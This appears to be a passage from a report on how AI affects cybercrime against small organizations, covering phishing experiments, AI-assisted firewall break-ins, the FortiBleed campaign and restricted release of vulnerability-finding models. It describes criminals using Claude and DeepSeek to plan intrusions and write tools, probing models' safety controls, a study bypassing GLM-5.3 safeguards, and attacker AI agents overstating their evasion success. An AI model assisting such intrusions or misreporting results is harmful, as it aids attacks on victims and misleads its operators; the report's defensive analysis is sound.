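| Participants | 101 volunteers | 7,741 employees |
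| Clicked on a generic email | 12% | About 4% |
| Clicked on an AI-personalized email | 54% | 10.0% |
| Clicked on a human expert's email | 54% (one text for the whole group) | 24.2% (a separate text for each person) |
| Cost of an AI-personalized email | About $0.04 | About $0.03 |

The larger study is the better guide to what happens at a workplace, but its 10% rate also depends on how the test was run. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and had told them to delete anything suspicious, which should have lowered the rate. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, whereas a criminal's emails would have to get past the filter.

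The two studies also got different results for human experts. In the first, the experts wrote one email about interdisciplinary research and sent it to everyone in their group. The AI matched that email, but this doesn't show that it can match a person who studies each target. In the second, a senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 employees and got 2.4 times the AI's click rate. Only 24 people clicked, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%, but even 16% is higher than the AI's rate.

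The AI was still far cheaper per click. At three cents an email and a 10% click rate, each click cost 30 cents. The researcher needed 29 minutes of work per click, which would cost about $2.64 at the Russian wage in Heiding's model. As in the $5 example, the automated attack was less effective but more profitable.

Personalizing emails is profitable under Heiding's assumptions, even though generic emails cost almost nothing. For every 100 emails, personalization adds $3 in costs and brings in about six more clicks, or roughly 50 cents per extra click. Under those assumptions, a click is worth about $3.20.

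Czybik and colleagues found public information on only about half of the employees, and couldn't personalize emails to the rest. Among those they found, people with little or moderate public information clicked about 12% of the time, twice as often as those with the most. A dental practice whose website has two lines about each hygienist may therefore give an attacker enough to write an effective personalized email, although university staff are not fully comparable to dental staff. The study also cites an experiment by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 participants, in which click rates for generic AI-written emails passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies. It is the closest evidence here to a direct comparison by size of organization.

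Other researchers avoid deceiving anyone. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had volunteers rate AI-written and real phishing emails, because sending such emails to their targets raises ethical problems. Ratings can help explain why an email convinces people, but they can't show how likely an attack is to succeed, which is required for the break-even calculation.

### Voice calls and whole intrusions

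There is much less data on voice fraud. Verizon found that the median success rate in phishing simulations, in which organizations send harmless lures to their own staff, was 40% higher for voice calls and text messages than for email. This is a relative difference, so if the rate for email were 4%, the rate for calls and texts would be 5.6%. The finding is based on 35 campaigns, combines calls with texts, and doesn't separate AI-generated voices from human callers.

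Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes advertisements on criminal forums for voice bots that make fraudulent calls, with enthusiastic customer reviews. The reviews are weak evidence that the bots work, but they suggest that people buy them. If a bot can hold a convincing conversation, phone fraud no longer requires a person to call each victim, and the practice manager's habit of trusting a familiar voice becomes a bigger weakness.

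Carlini and colleagues tested single steps of an intrusion. They gave a model access to five different web servers, and it altered the login code on all of them to record passwords, though it failed to restart one. Because the model already had access, the test didn't measure the cost of breaking in. Attackers have since tried to automate more of the sequence. Sophos mentions a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets in 2025, but considers fully autonomous intrusion campaigns unconfirmed at scale. That judgment is based on what investigators have caught criminals doing, and current models may be capable of more.

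### The costs that AI leaves in place

The simple break-even formula treats the attack as finished once the victim falls for it. A criminal then has to negotiate with the victim, collect the money and launder it, and some of these costs arise anew with every victim. If *h* is that extra cost, the formula becomes:

break-even loss = (cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success) + *h*

With *h* at an illustrative $2,000, cutting the cost of an attempt a hundredfold, from $500 to $5, lowers the break-even loss only twelvefold, from $27,000 to $2,250. Even if attempts were free, it would be $2,000. The practice's $4,000 supplier payment would still be worth stealing, but a $500 one wouldn't.

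Laundering is probably the hardest of these costs to reduce. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so criminals use money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on in an irreversible form. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* notes that a mule can handle only one or two transfers before they start to bounce. The supply of mules therefore limits the business more than the supply of stolen passwords does. AI might ease this limit a little, since Sophos reports that criminals use face-swapping tools to get past identity checks, but somebody still has to move the money.

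In one scam that Sophos investigated, a British victim lost hundreds of thousands of pounds to a fake investment platform after months of group chats in which a different person appeared to play each character. When the victim worried about keeping almost £20,000 in cash at home, the criminals sent a courier to collect it within 24 hours. This much labor makes sense only for a large theft, because paying for it would use up the proceeds of a small one.

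Negotiation looks easier to automate. In one ransomware case, Sophos strongly suspects that the attacker used AI to write a report on the stolen data, including the legal risks of its exposure, to press the victim to pay. Criminals once had to skim thousands of unfamiliar files to write such a report, but with AI they can now produce one even when the victim is a small firm.

Competition also reduces attackers' gains because, as Florêncio and Herley point out, several attackers may reach the same victim and have to share the proceeds. If AI lets in many new criminals, each may earn less, though this would do little to help the victims.

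### Whether cheaper defense makes up for it

Defenders can use the same models. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails, it flagged 97% of them. In the example with $5 attempts and a 2% chance of success, a filter that good would cut the chance to 0.055% and raise the break-even loss from $250 to about $9,100, making the dental practice a poor target again.

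But 301 of the 363 emails came from the researchers' own phishing tool. The model caught 81% of the 53 taken from public phishing databases, which would raise the break-even loss only to about $1,300. It flagged none of the legitimate emails, but there were only 18, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. At that rate, a practice would lose about one genuine email in seven and would soon switch the filter off.

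Cheap filtering helps small organizations most if their email provider runs it for everyone. Nobody at the practice then has to choose or configure anything, and by Florêncio and Herley's logic each additional protected inbox lowers the return on attacking the rest. Software flaws are harder to fix for everyone at once. In 2025, organizations in Verizon's data fully fixed 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Sophos describes a flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours after someone published a demonstration. AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but organizations still have to install the fixes.

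BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutes behind the larger phishing study, advises organizations to assume that personalized phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to limit what an intruder can do with any one account. This is sound advice for an organization with security staff.

### Familiar attacks, done faster

Experiments measure what a criminal could do, but Verizon has data on what attackers actually do. The median attacker had researched or used AI for 15 documented techniques, and some had done so for 40 or 50. When attackers used AI to develop malware, the typical technique already appeared in 55 known examples of malware. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example.

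The count includes techniques that attackers only asked about, so it is weak evidence of how often AI made an attack succeed. The data also predate the stronger models of 2026. The lack of novelty should not reassure small organizations, because they may have no defense even against the 55 old versions. New techniques are a greater concern for a bank with a full security team than for a dentist.

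Sophos likewise found AI speeding up familiar operations, with limited evidence of new kinds of attack. In May 2026 it discovered an attacker running about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network. The agents wrote malware, tested it against security products and improved it, producing nearly 80 modules. A person still reviewed the results. Sophos estimates that the setup cut weeks of work to days. The attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware. In their notes, the agents reported near-universal success at evading the security products, including Sophos' own. Sophos says the evidence didn't fully support this, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

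On the forums that Sophos follows, some criminals recruit AI specialists, while others dismiss the technology or worry that it will take their work.

### Why victims can't tell

Sophos could study those agents only because the attacker had left the full set of tools on a device that its analysts could examine. Attackers usually use AI on their own systems, leaving no trace of it on the victim's, so Sophos believes that AI plays a part in more attacks than any security company can prove. AI's role can also be overstated. Supposed AI-powered ransomware that the security company ESET discovered in 2025 was most likely an academic prototype.

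A widely reported statistic on AI-enabled attacks relies on the judgment of small businesses, which have much less evidence to go on than a forensic team. *4 in 5 Small Businesses Had Cyberattacks Last Year* (Popescu, 2026) covers a survey of more than 650 companies by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit that helps victims. Of the small businesses that had suffered an attack or breach, 41% said AI was the root cause of a recent one. The headline reported this as almost half of all attacks, but 41% is a share of victims, many of which had been hit more than once.

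The figure measures what owners believe, and a well-written email may come from a language model or from a criminal who writes well. The survey would show 41% if AI was involved in 10% of cases, 80% of those victims recognized it, and 37% of the other victims wrongly blamed AI. It would also show 41% if AI was involved in 70% of cases, 50% of those victims recognized it, and 20% of the others wrongly blamed AI.

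AI was not among the causes listed in the 2024 survey, so the jump to 41% in one year partly reflects its addition to the list. "Root cause" is also an odd label for a tool. If an attacker uses an AI-written email to steal a password and the account has no second login step, the owner could reasonably name either AI or the missing step as the cause.

The companies surveyed don't look typical, either. Four in five reported a breach within a year, and 37% put their losses above $500,000 per incident. By comparison, the median insurance claim from small American firms was about $38,000. Popescu's article doesn't explain the difference.

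Even a perfect record of which attacks used AI would not show how many attacks happened only because of AI. A criminal who uses a model to write an invoice email might otherwise have written it by hand, with the same result. If the break-even argument is right, organizations that criminals used to ignore should suffer more successful attacks with small losses. Testing this would require records that run through 2026 and include small losses, which insurers' files mostly omit.

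## One attacker with AI tools and 600 firewalls

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, made by the security company Fortinet, in over 55 countries. The main account of the campaign is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by researchers at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS believes the attacker was one person or a small group with low to medium technical skill, who wanted money and had no government backing.

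AWS knows this much because the attacker kept attack plans, victims' passwords and source code on a server that anyone could read. Other researchers say the campaign began in December 2025, according to *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices* (Cimpanu, 2026). They generally thought the attacker was an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access to others, such as ransomware groups.

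### An open page and a weak password

Staff who work from home often connect to their organization's network through its FortiGate, and administrators change the device's settings on a management page. If that page is open to the internet, anyone can find it and try to log in. The attacker's software searched for such pages and tried common passwords. The compromised devices didn't require a second login factor, so a correct guess was enough. AWS saw no sign that the attacker got in through a flaw in Fortinet's software.

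The dental practice's IT contractor might leave the management page open so that it can fix problems remotely. The contractor could restrict access to its own internet address, but it may not think to do so.

The firewall's settings file held administrators' passwords, a map of the network, and the passwords staff used to connect from home, which the attacker could recover. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* links this password recovery to a weakness known since 2019. With the passwords, the attacker could connect as an employee.

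At several organizations, the attacker then copied the full password database from Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who can log in to what. The attacker also targeted backup servers. Criminals often do this before a ransomware attack, since a victim without backups has more reason to pay. AWS doesn't report any ransomware or payments in this campaign, so the victims' losses are unknown.

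### What AI supplied

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. AI wrote attack plans with steps, time estimates and expected success rates. It also wrote much of the attacker's software, including programs that sorted the stolen settings, connected to victims' networks and ranked the computers inside. AWS recognized AI-written code partly by its style, such as comments that only repeated a function's name. The programs worked except in unusual cases.

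During at least one break-in, the attacker also gave an AI service the complete layout of the victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked how to reach systems that their own tools couldn't.

AWS doesn't name the AI services, but CyberInsider describes a parallel investigation of a server that appears to belong to the same attacker. The server held over 1,400 files, which indicate that the attacker used DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. Accounts differ on which model did what. Cimpanu says DeepSeek wrote the scanning programs, while Cyberwarzone, a small security news site, says it drew up attack plans. The attacker had also allowed Claude to run attack tools without asking each time.

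According to the server's logs, one batch of work covered 2,516 targets in 106 countries. It is unclear how this fits with AWS's count of 600 firewalls. If each target was a different firewall whose settings the attacker had already stolen, AWS counted only about a quarter of them.

AWS thinks an operation of this size would have taken a much larger and more skilled team without AI. This is plausible for the tools and the advice, given how poorly the attacker coped when a plan failed. It is less convincing for the logins, because criminals were trying common passwords on thousands of machines long before language models existed. Amazon also sells AI and security services, and AWS recommends several of its own products at the end of the post.

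### Where the attack stopped

The attacker failed at nearly everything beyond the simplest automated steps. Their notes record services the owners had patched, connections the owners had closed, and known flaws that didn't apply to the victim's operating system. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them or work out why they had failed. When a network was difficult to attack, they moved on to an easier one.

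In one confirmed case, the attacker got in but concluded that they had no way to attack the main systems, which they judged "well-protected". Basic protection can therefore still limit the damage when an organization has left an easy way in.

An attacker with a long list of targets has good reason to move on from a difficult network, because an extra day spent there could go to the next few hundred. As AI reduces the effort each new attempt takes, persistence becomes a worse use of time. An organization can therefore escape this kind of attacker without excellent security, as long as it is more trouble to break into than the next one on the list.

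Whether one organization's protection raises the risk for others depends on whether the attacker runs out of time or targets first. Suppose 40 organizations have weak passwords and the attacker has time to work through ten of their networks a month. Each organization then has a one-in-four chance of being a victim that month. If 20 of them turn on a second login factor, the chance for the other 20 rises to one in two, and the attacker still has ten victims. If the attacker had time for all 40, the same change would cut the number of victims from 40 to 20, and the unprotected organizations would be no worse off because they would have been victims anyway.

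This attacker seems to have been short of time. They got into more than 600 firewalls, but AWS reports that they took over Active Directory only at "multiple" organizations. When an attacker is short of time, protecting one organization partly shifts the harm to unprotected ones. Better AI would let one attacker handle more networks at once. That would reduce the shifting, but only because more of the unprotected organizations would be hit anyway.

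The finding may apply mainly to clumsy attackers. AWS could study this one because they left their server open. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, learned about another AI-assisted campaign in much the same way, when the attacker's AI agent started a file server and exposed its own working files. That attacker mainly used an agent called Hermes, which used a DeepSeek model for reasoning. More careful criminals are less likely to appear in such reports and may be harder to deter.

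### The same firewalls, on a larger scale

AWS does not break down the victims by size. According to Cybersecurity Dive, their only apparent common feature was a FortiGate firewall accessible from the internet. Small organizations are plausible victims because they often lack basic protection, but that is an inference.

FortiBleed, a larger campaign against the same firewalls, was under way by February 2026. It has no known link to the attacker in AWS's report, but its operators also relied on weak, reused or leaked passwords. Once inside a firewall, they recorded other passwords as staff used them. In October, the FBI and the Secret Service said that more than 86,000 devices in 194 countries had been compromised (Greig, 2026, *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*).

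*Dismantling FortiBleed* (2026), by the threat intelligence vendor SOCRadar, sorted the organizations in the attackers' files by number of employees. The shares below exclude organizations of unknown size.

| Employees | Organizations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 36 | 0.2% |
| 11–50 | 4,302 | 19.9% |
| 51–200 | 9,911 | 45.9% |
| 201–500 | 5,171 | 24.0% |
| 501–1,000 | 444 | 2.1% |
| More than 1,000 | 1,715 | 7.9% |

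About two-thirds of the organizations had 200 employees or fewer. SOCRadar attributes this to such organizations being big enough to own a FortiGate firewall but too small to have anyone monitoring it. The very smallest organizations hardly appear, perhaps because many use only the router that came with their internet connection.

As in the victim statistics, smaller organizations make up most of the list, but any given larger organization is more likely to appear on it. If the affected countries had Britain's mix of business sizes, an organization with more than 50 employees would be about 20 times as likely to appear as one with 11 to 50, the group that includes the dental practice. The ratio is rough because the largest numbers of affected organizations were in India, the United States and Taiwan.

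An organization could also appear in the files without having suffered a serious break-in. OffSeq's *Inside the FortiBleed Open Directory* counts 21,632 affected domains (internet names, roughly one per organization), but reports evidence that the attackers got into the internal network for only 918 of them. The attackers ranked targets by revenue to decide where to focus, so those 918 organizations may well be larger than the ones in the table. They included a defense contractor, and Claims Journal's *Major Hack Campaign Against Fortinet Devices Compromised Prominent Organizations* (2026) also reported well-known victims.

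SOCRadar's *FortiBleed Unmasked* (2026) links the campaign to two ransomware groups, INC and Lynx, with more than 20 people in the operation. An internal spreadsheet gives more detail on how they chose targets. Most targets had annual revenue between $5 million and $100 million, and the operators marked some organizations, often schools, hospitals and social organizations, as "not interesting". Having little money to steal may protect a charity better than its firewall does, although the attackers could still sell the access to someone less selective.

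The spreadsheet also suggests that breaking in is no longer the main cost of an attack. The three busiest operators recorded about 8,000 password checks and 383 cases of administrator access. Greig reports that at least 12 organizations had their data encrypted. The group also sold access, so other criminals may have attacked more. Still, the gap between the access gained and the encryption reported fits the earlier break-even calculation, which included the cost of the work after a break-in.

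Recovery can be difficult for the organizations that are hit. The attackers added their own accounts to firewalls, so changing the old password doesn't lock them out. They may also disable the owner's account. A practice in that position needs an expert, probably at short notice and when thousands of other FortiGate owners need one too.

These attackers used AI more ambitiously than the one in AWS's report. One of them, known as Toxman, built a system of several AI agents to search open-source software for unreported flaws. SOCRadar thinks it highly likely that Toxman found and used one in Nextcloud, a file-sharing program, though its researchers were still checking. Installing every update doesn't protect against a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. If such searches become routine, the basic precautions that defeated the first attacker will be less reliable.

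### One provider, many clients

Some of the 600 firewalls had neighboring internet addresses or shared the same unusual setup. AWS concluded that these clusters belonged to managed service providers or to large organizations, but it couldn't tell which. The difference matters for small organizations, because a cluster of 50 firewalls could be the branches of one bank or 50 separate clinics with the same IT firm.

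A provider can expose its clients in two ways. It may give every client's firewall the same administrator password, so that one correct guess opens all of them. Or an attacker may break into the provider itself and take over the accounts its technicians use to work on clients' networks. The attacker can then enter those networks without guessing the clients' own passwords, however strong they are.

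Sharing an IT provider also makes it more likely that many practices are hit together. Suppose that 300 practices each have a 2% chance of a break-in every year. If the break-ins are unrelated, about six practices have one in a typical year, and an IT firm can probably help six clients. If the only danger is a break-in at the provider that affects all 300, also with a 2% chance each year, the long-run average is still six a year. But on average, no practice is hit in 49 years out of 50, and in the other year all 300 need help at once, while the provider they would normally call is dealing with its own break-in.

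A provider is also a more valuable target than any one of its clients, so it is probably more likely to be attacked, though it can afford better security. A small organization may still be safer with a competent provider than on its own, but it has few ways to judge a provider's competence before signing a contract.

IT services was the largest identified sector in the FortiBleed files, with 1,955 organizations, or 8.4% of the total. SOCRadar believes the attackers chose these companies to reach their customers, but the sector may rank first simply because IT companies own a lot of firewalls. Either way, their customers could be exposed without being counted.

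### Who could have stopped it

Several parties could have interrupted the campaign that AWS described, at different steps.

| Step | Who could have acted |
|---|---|
| Finding the firewall | Fortinet, by making it harder to open the management page to the whole internet; the managed service provider or owner, by closing it |
| Logging in | Fortinet, by requiring a second factor; the provider or owner, by turning one on |
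| Recovering stored passwords | Fortinet, by protecting them better; the provider or owner, by using different passwords elsewhere |
| Planning and writing tools | The AI companies, by refusing requests or closing accounts |
| Spreading through the network | The provider or owner, by installing updates and isolating backups |

The AI companies could have noticed some of this, since the attacker sent one of them a victim's network layout and passwords. But security consultants, whom organizations pay to test their defenses, might send a similar request, so it is unclear how much a provider can tell from such requests. The attacker was also using a second service and could have relied on it if the first had refused. The FortiBleed group had even more choice because it paid for access through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. It also researched ways around the models'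 safety controls. A refusal by any one company would probably have slowed these attackers without stopping them.

A second login factor would probably have kept the attacker AWS described out of most of the 600 firewalls, however good the AI's advice was. An owner who knows the setting exists can turn it on quickly, and a managed service provider can turn it on for all its clients. Fortinet could require it for every new customer, whether or not the law does. According to CRN's *AI Let 'Unsophisticated' Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, Fortinet had not responded to a request for comment by press time.

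AWS advised the firewalls' owners to close the management page, change the passwords, turn on multi-factor authentication, check for unfamiliar accounts and look through the connection logs. US and British authorities issued similar warnings about FortiBleed in June, yet the campaign was still running in October. The dental practice could follow most of this advice in an afternoon if its manager knew the firewall's model, had read the warning and could log in to the device. More likely, the practice would depend on its contractor having read the warning.

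## The restricted release of models that find software flaws

The attacker who got into 600 firewalls guessed passwords and didn't need a flaw in their software. Most programs do contain serious flaws, but many go unnoticed for years because few people can find them and turn them into exploits, which are working methods of attack. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws largely on its own. Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public.

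Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before criminals had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic later put the total at about 50.

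On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on any one of most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access. The dental practice and the company that makes its patient records software would not have qualified.

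### Ten thousand flaws in a month

The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. A bank in the program also used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

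Some of the 10,000 flaws that the partners counted may be less serious than they look. Anthropic separately used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Mythos rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real flaws and 62% were serious. If the partners' count had the same error rate, the number of serious flaws would be closer to 6,000.

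Repairs were much slower. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source developers, who had fixed 75. It had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon and thought its count had missed some. It acknowledged, though, that Mythos was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers.

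### Who can get access in December 2026

Access widened unevenly after June. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos model with safeguards that block work useful to attackers. The US government then used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers the newest version.

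On October 6, Anthropic opened three levels of vetted access. It moved existing Glasswing members to the highest one, Specialized Access, which is for testing systems such as power grids. For most small organizations, the relevant level is Defense Access, which covers work such as investigating break-ins and confirming flaws. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out these conditions:

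| Applicant | Possible route | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer software maintainer | Defense Access as an individual | A paid Claude plan and government photo ID |
| Small bank, hospital or utility | Defense Access as an organization | Business registration, a description of its security work, multi-factor authentication |
| Managed service provider | Vetted access, plus separate approval for each service it sells | Its own staff operate the model; clients get only finished work |
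| Small security testing firm | Red Team Access, for simulated attacks | At least two certified testers and evidence of recent work, or a recognized accreditation |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. From December 15, applicants will need a form of multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. A small hospital whose only IT employee regularly handles security might qualify. But Anthropic can refuse applicants because of their country's legal environment or because it can't verify who they are, according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

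OpenAI offered broader access than Anthropic from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program gives users more capable tools as they pass stricter checks. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the much smaller group that Anthropic had given access. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the company's principle as broad access that "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". SecurityBrief UK noted that the program emphasizes smaller teams and open-source maintainers.

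OpenAI still limited the preview of a more specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure. Its mid-2026 rules also barred approved users from extending access to outside customers. For example, a managed service provider with 300 dental practices as clients could use the tools to protect its own network but couldn't offer them to those practices. Anthropic's separate approval for client work is therefore more useful to small organizations, as long as their IT firms apply for it.

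These programs give the companies a good deal of power over other people's security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. An organization that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days.

### Whether small organizations gain or lose

The case for restriction is that small organizations benefit when their suppliers fix software flaws. The dental practice probably reads its email in a browser made by one Glasswing partner, on an operating system made by another. If its email provider repairs a flaw on its own servers, the practice is safer without doing anything.

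Restriction also delayed the spread of a dangerous capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated networks. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a network that imitates a small, weakly defended company. An unrestricted release in April would have let criminals try such attacks on real companies.

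The argument against restricted release is that it protects the organizations that already have the best defenses. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Surnow argues that small and foreign firms may suffer the heaviest losses. Anthropic selected large organizations for access because of their importance and strong security, so Surnow expected small firms to remain without it. Even with access, small firms might not be able to afford the computing or the staff. Attackers looking for large payouts may turn to wealthy companies abroad, while small firms may suffer most within the United States.

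Surnow supports this prediction with evidence about who has access and money, not with data on losses by firm size. Large firms account for at least about half of recorded losses, so the prediction is more plausible for losses relative to revenue than for total losses. It also depends on attackers moving from well-defended firms to weaker ones, which they would do mainly if they lacked the time to attack both.

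Part of the argument is out of date because the October changes let small firms apply for Mythos. Computing is also cheaper. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word or of code. Having a model read a ten-million-token program once would have cost $250 at Mythos Preview's price and would cost $80 at Mythos 5.2's. A real scan costs more because the model rereads code and writes reports, but the price would no longer stop most software companies. Surnow's point about staff holds up better because someone still has to judge the findings and repair the code.

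Access would do little for the dental practice, which has no code of its own to scan. It needs its suppliers to have access, but Anthropic's selection test, based on 100 million affected people, favors operating systems and browsers over a records program with a few thousand customers. Such programs become more attractive to criminals as flaws become easier to find.

For foreign organizations, Surnow's concern has more direct support. The export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access first to a set of American organizations. A hospital outside the United States that had built its defenses around the model could have lost access to it. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to give access to more organizations in other countries.

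Others thought the dispute would soon stop mattering. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had closed the gap with the leading closed ones. By late September, Anthropic's own researchers agreed that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a US government testing center also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

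Better software would prevent only some break-ins, because stolen passwords and deceptive emails would still work on a practice whose software had no flaws. Attackers first got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches in Verizon's data, and in 20% of those in healthcare.

### One flaw, from discovery to the dental practice

One of the flaws Mythos found was in wolfSSL, a library of ready-made cryptography code used in billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that devices use to check that they have reached the real website, so a fake bank site could have looked genuine. The developers have since fixed the flaw. Suppose the dental practice's internet phone system contains wolfSSL.

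| Step | Who does it | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor notified | Anthropic or an outside security firm confirms the flaw and writes to wolfSSL's developers | A backlog of other flaws to check and report |
| Fix written | wolfSSL's developers | Too few people for too many reports |
| Fix published | wolfSSL's developers, then the maker of the phone system, which has to build the new code into its own update | A maker that is slow or has stopped supporting the product |
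| Fix installed | The practice or its IT contractor | Nobody at the practice knows that the phones contain wolfSSL |

People who find a software flaw usually give the developer 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. If the fix comes sooner, they usually publish about 45 days after it, so that users have time to update. Anthropic follows this convention.

The small organization is responsible only for the last step, installing the update, but the earlier steps don't protect it until someone does this. Releasing a fix also makes devices without it easier targets than before, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the code to find the flaw.

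AI has made that comparison much cheaper. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet delivered to users to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A malicious webpage could have copied files from the computer of anyone who opened it in those versions. The tests ran offline, without human help. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that the same approach failed on Google's Chrome browser, though a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

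An attacker pays that $1,000 once. It adds only a dollar to the cost of each attack if there are 1,000 victims, so even a small practice would be worth attacking.

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update late. This helps less when a model can learn enough from the changed code to exploit the flaw. Withholding the fix doesn't solve the problem, because criminals may find the flaw themselves.

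### How much time the head start gives

The head start helps the dental practice only if the repaired software is running there before criminals have a model that can find the same flaw. The time to spare is:

days left = lag of open-weight models − days to write the fix − days to install it

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, which is equivalent to 183 to 213 days. If developers need the full 90 days to publish a fix, and installing it completely takes another 43 days, the median in Verizon's data, that would leave 50 to 80 days before open-weight models catch up.

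This probably overstates the lag. Epoch compared GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model available in October, with closed models from six or seven months earlier, but GLM-5.3 had come out before October. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai would hold back the model's files for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. That delay would end only 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

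| Head start used in the calculation | Length in days | Left after 90 days to fix and 43 to install |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate | 183–213 | 50–80 |
| Epoch's estimate, for a supplier admitted on June 2 | 127–157 | −6 to 24 |
| AISI's July estimate, four to seven months | 122–213 | −11 to 80 |
| Mythos Preview's announcement to GLM-5.3's planned release | 143 | 10 |

The last row slightly understates the head start, because GLM-5.3 is not quite as strong as Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index and Mythos Preview scores 165, but they warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

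AISI's estimate comes from its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that the lag had shrunk from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. The estimate has broadly held since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese model whose files came out in November matches Anthropic's restricted model from June. That head start of about five months would leave roughly 19 days.

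Each row also assumes that the supplier finds the flaw on the first day it has access. Finding it two months later would use up most or all of the margin. On the other hand, Anthropic found that fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Assuming 14 days instead of 90 would add 76 days to each row. But developers had fixed only a small share of the reported flaws by then, and the quickest fixes come first, so the average probably rose later.

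Installation time is the least certain part of the calculation. Verizon's median of 43 days presumably covers only completed repairs, since organizations fully fixed just 26% of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. If the practice didn't fully fix a flaw, it would still be exposed when the head start ended, however long that was.

Verizon's figures cover organizations of all sizes and predate Mythos. A dental practice with twelve computers that update themselves might install fixes faster than a hospital group that tests every change, but the practice's firewall and phone system might go unpatched until the contractor's next visit, or much longer. The number of fixes is also growing. The median organization in Verizon's data had 50% more critical flaws to repair than a year earlier. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of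 disclosures in October 2026 that strained the specialists who respond to attacks.

The lag also matters only while the flaw is secret, because attackers can work backward from a published fix to find the flaw. Surnow puts the time from a flaw's disclosure to its use in attacks at 1.5 days in 2026, down from 2.3 years in 2018. If the practice takes 43 days to install the fix, it is exposed for about six weeks, regardless of which company has the strongest model.

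### Remedies for the last step

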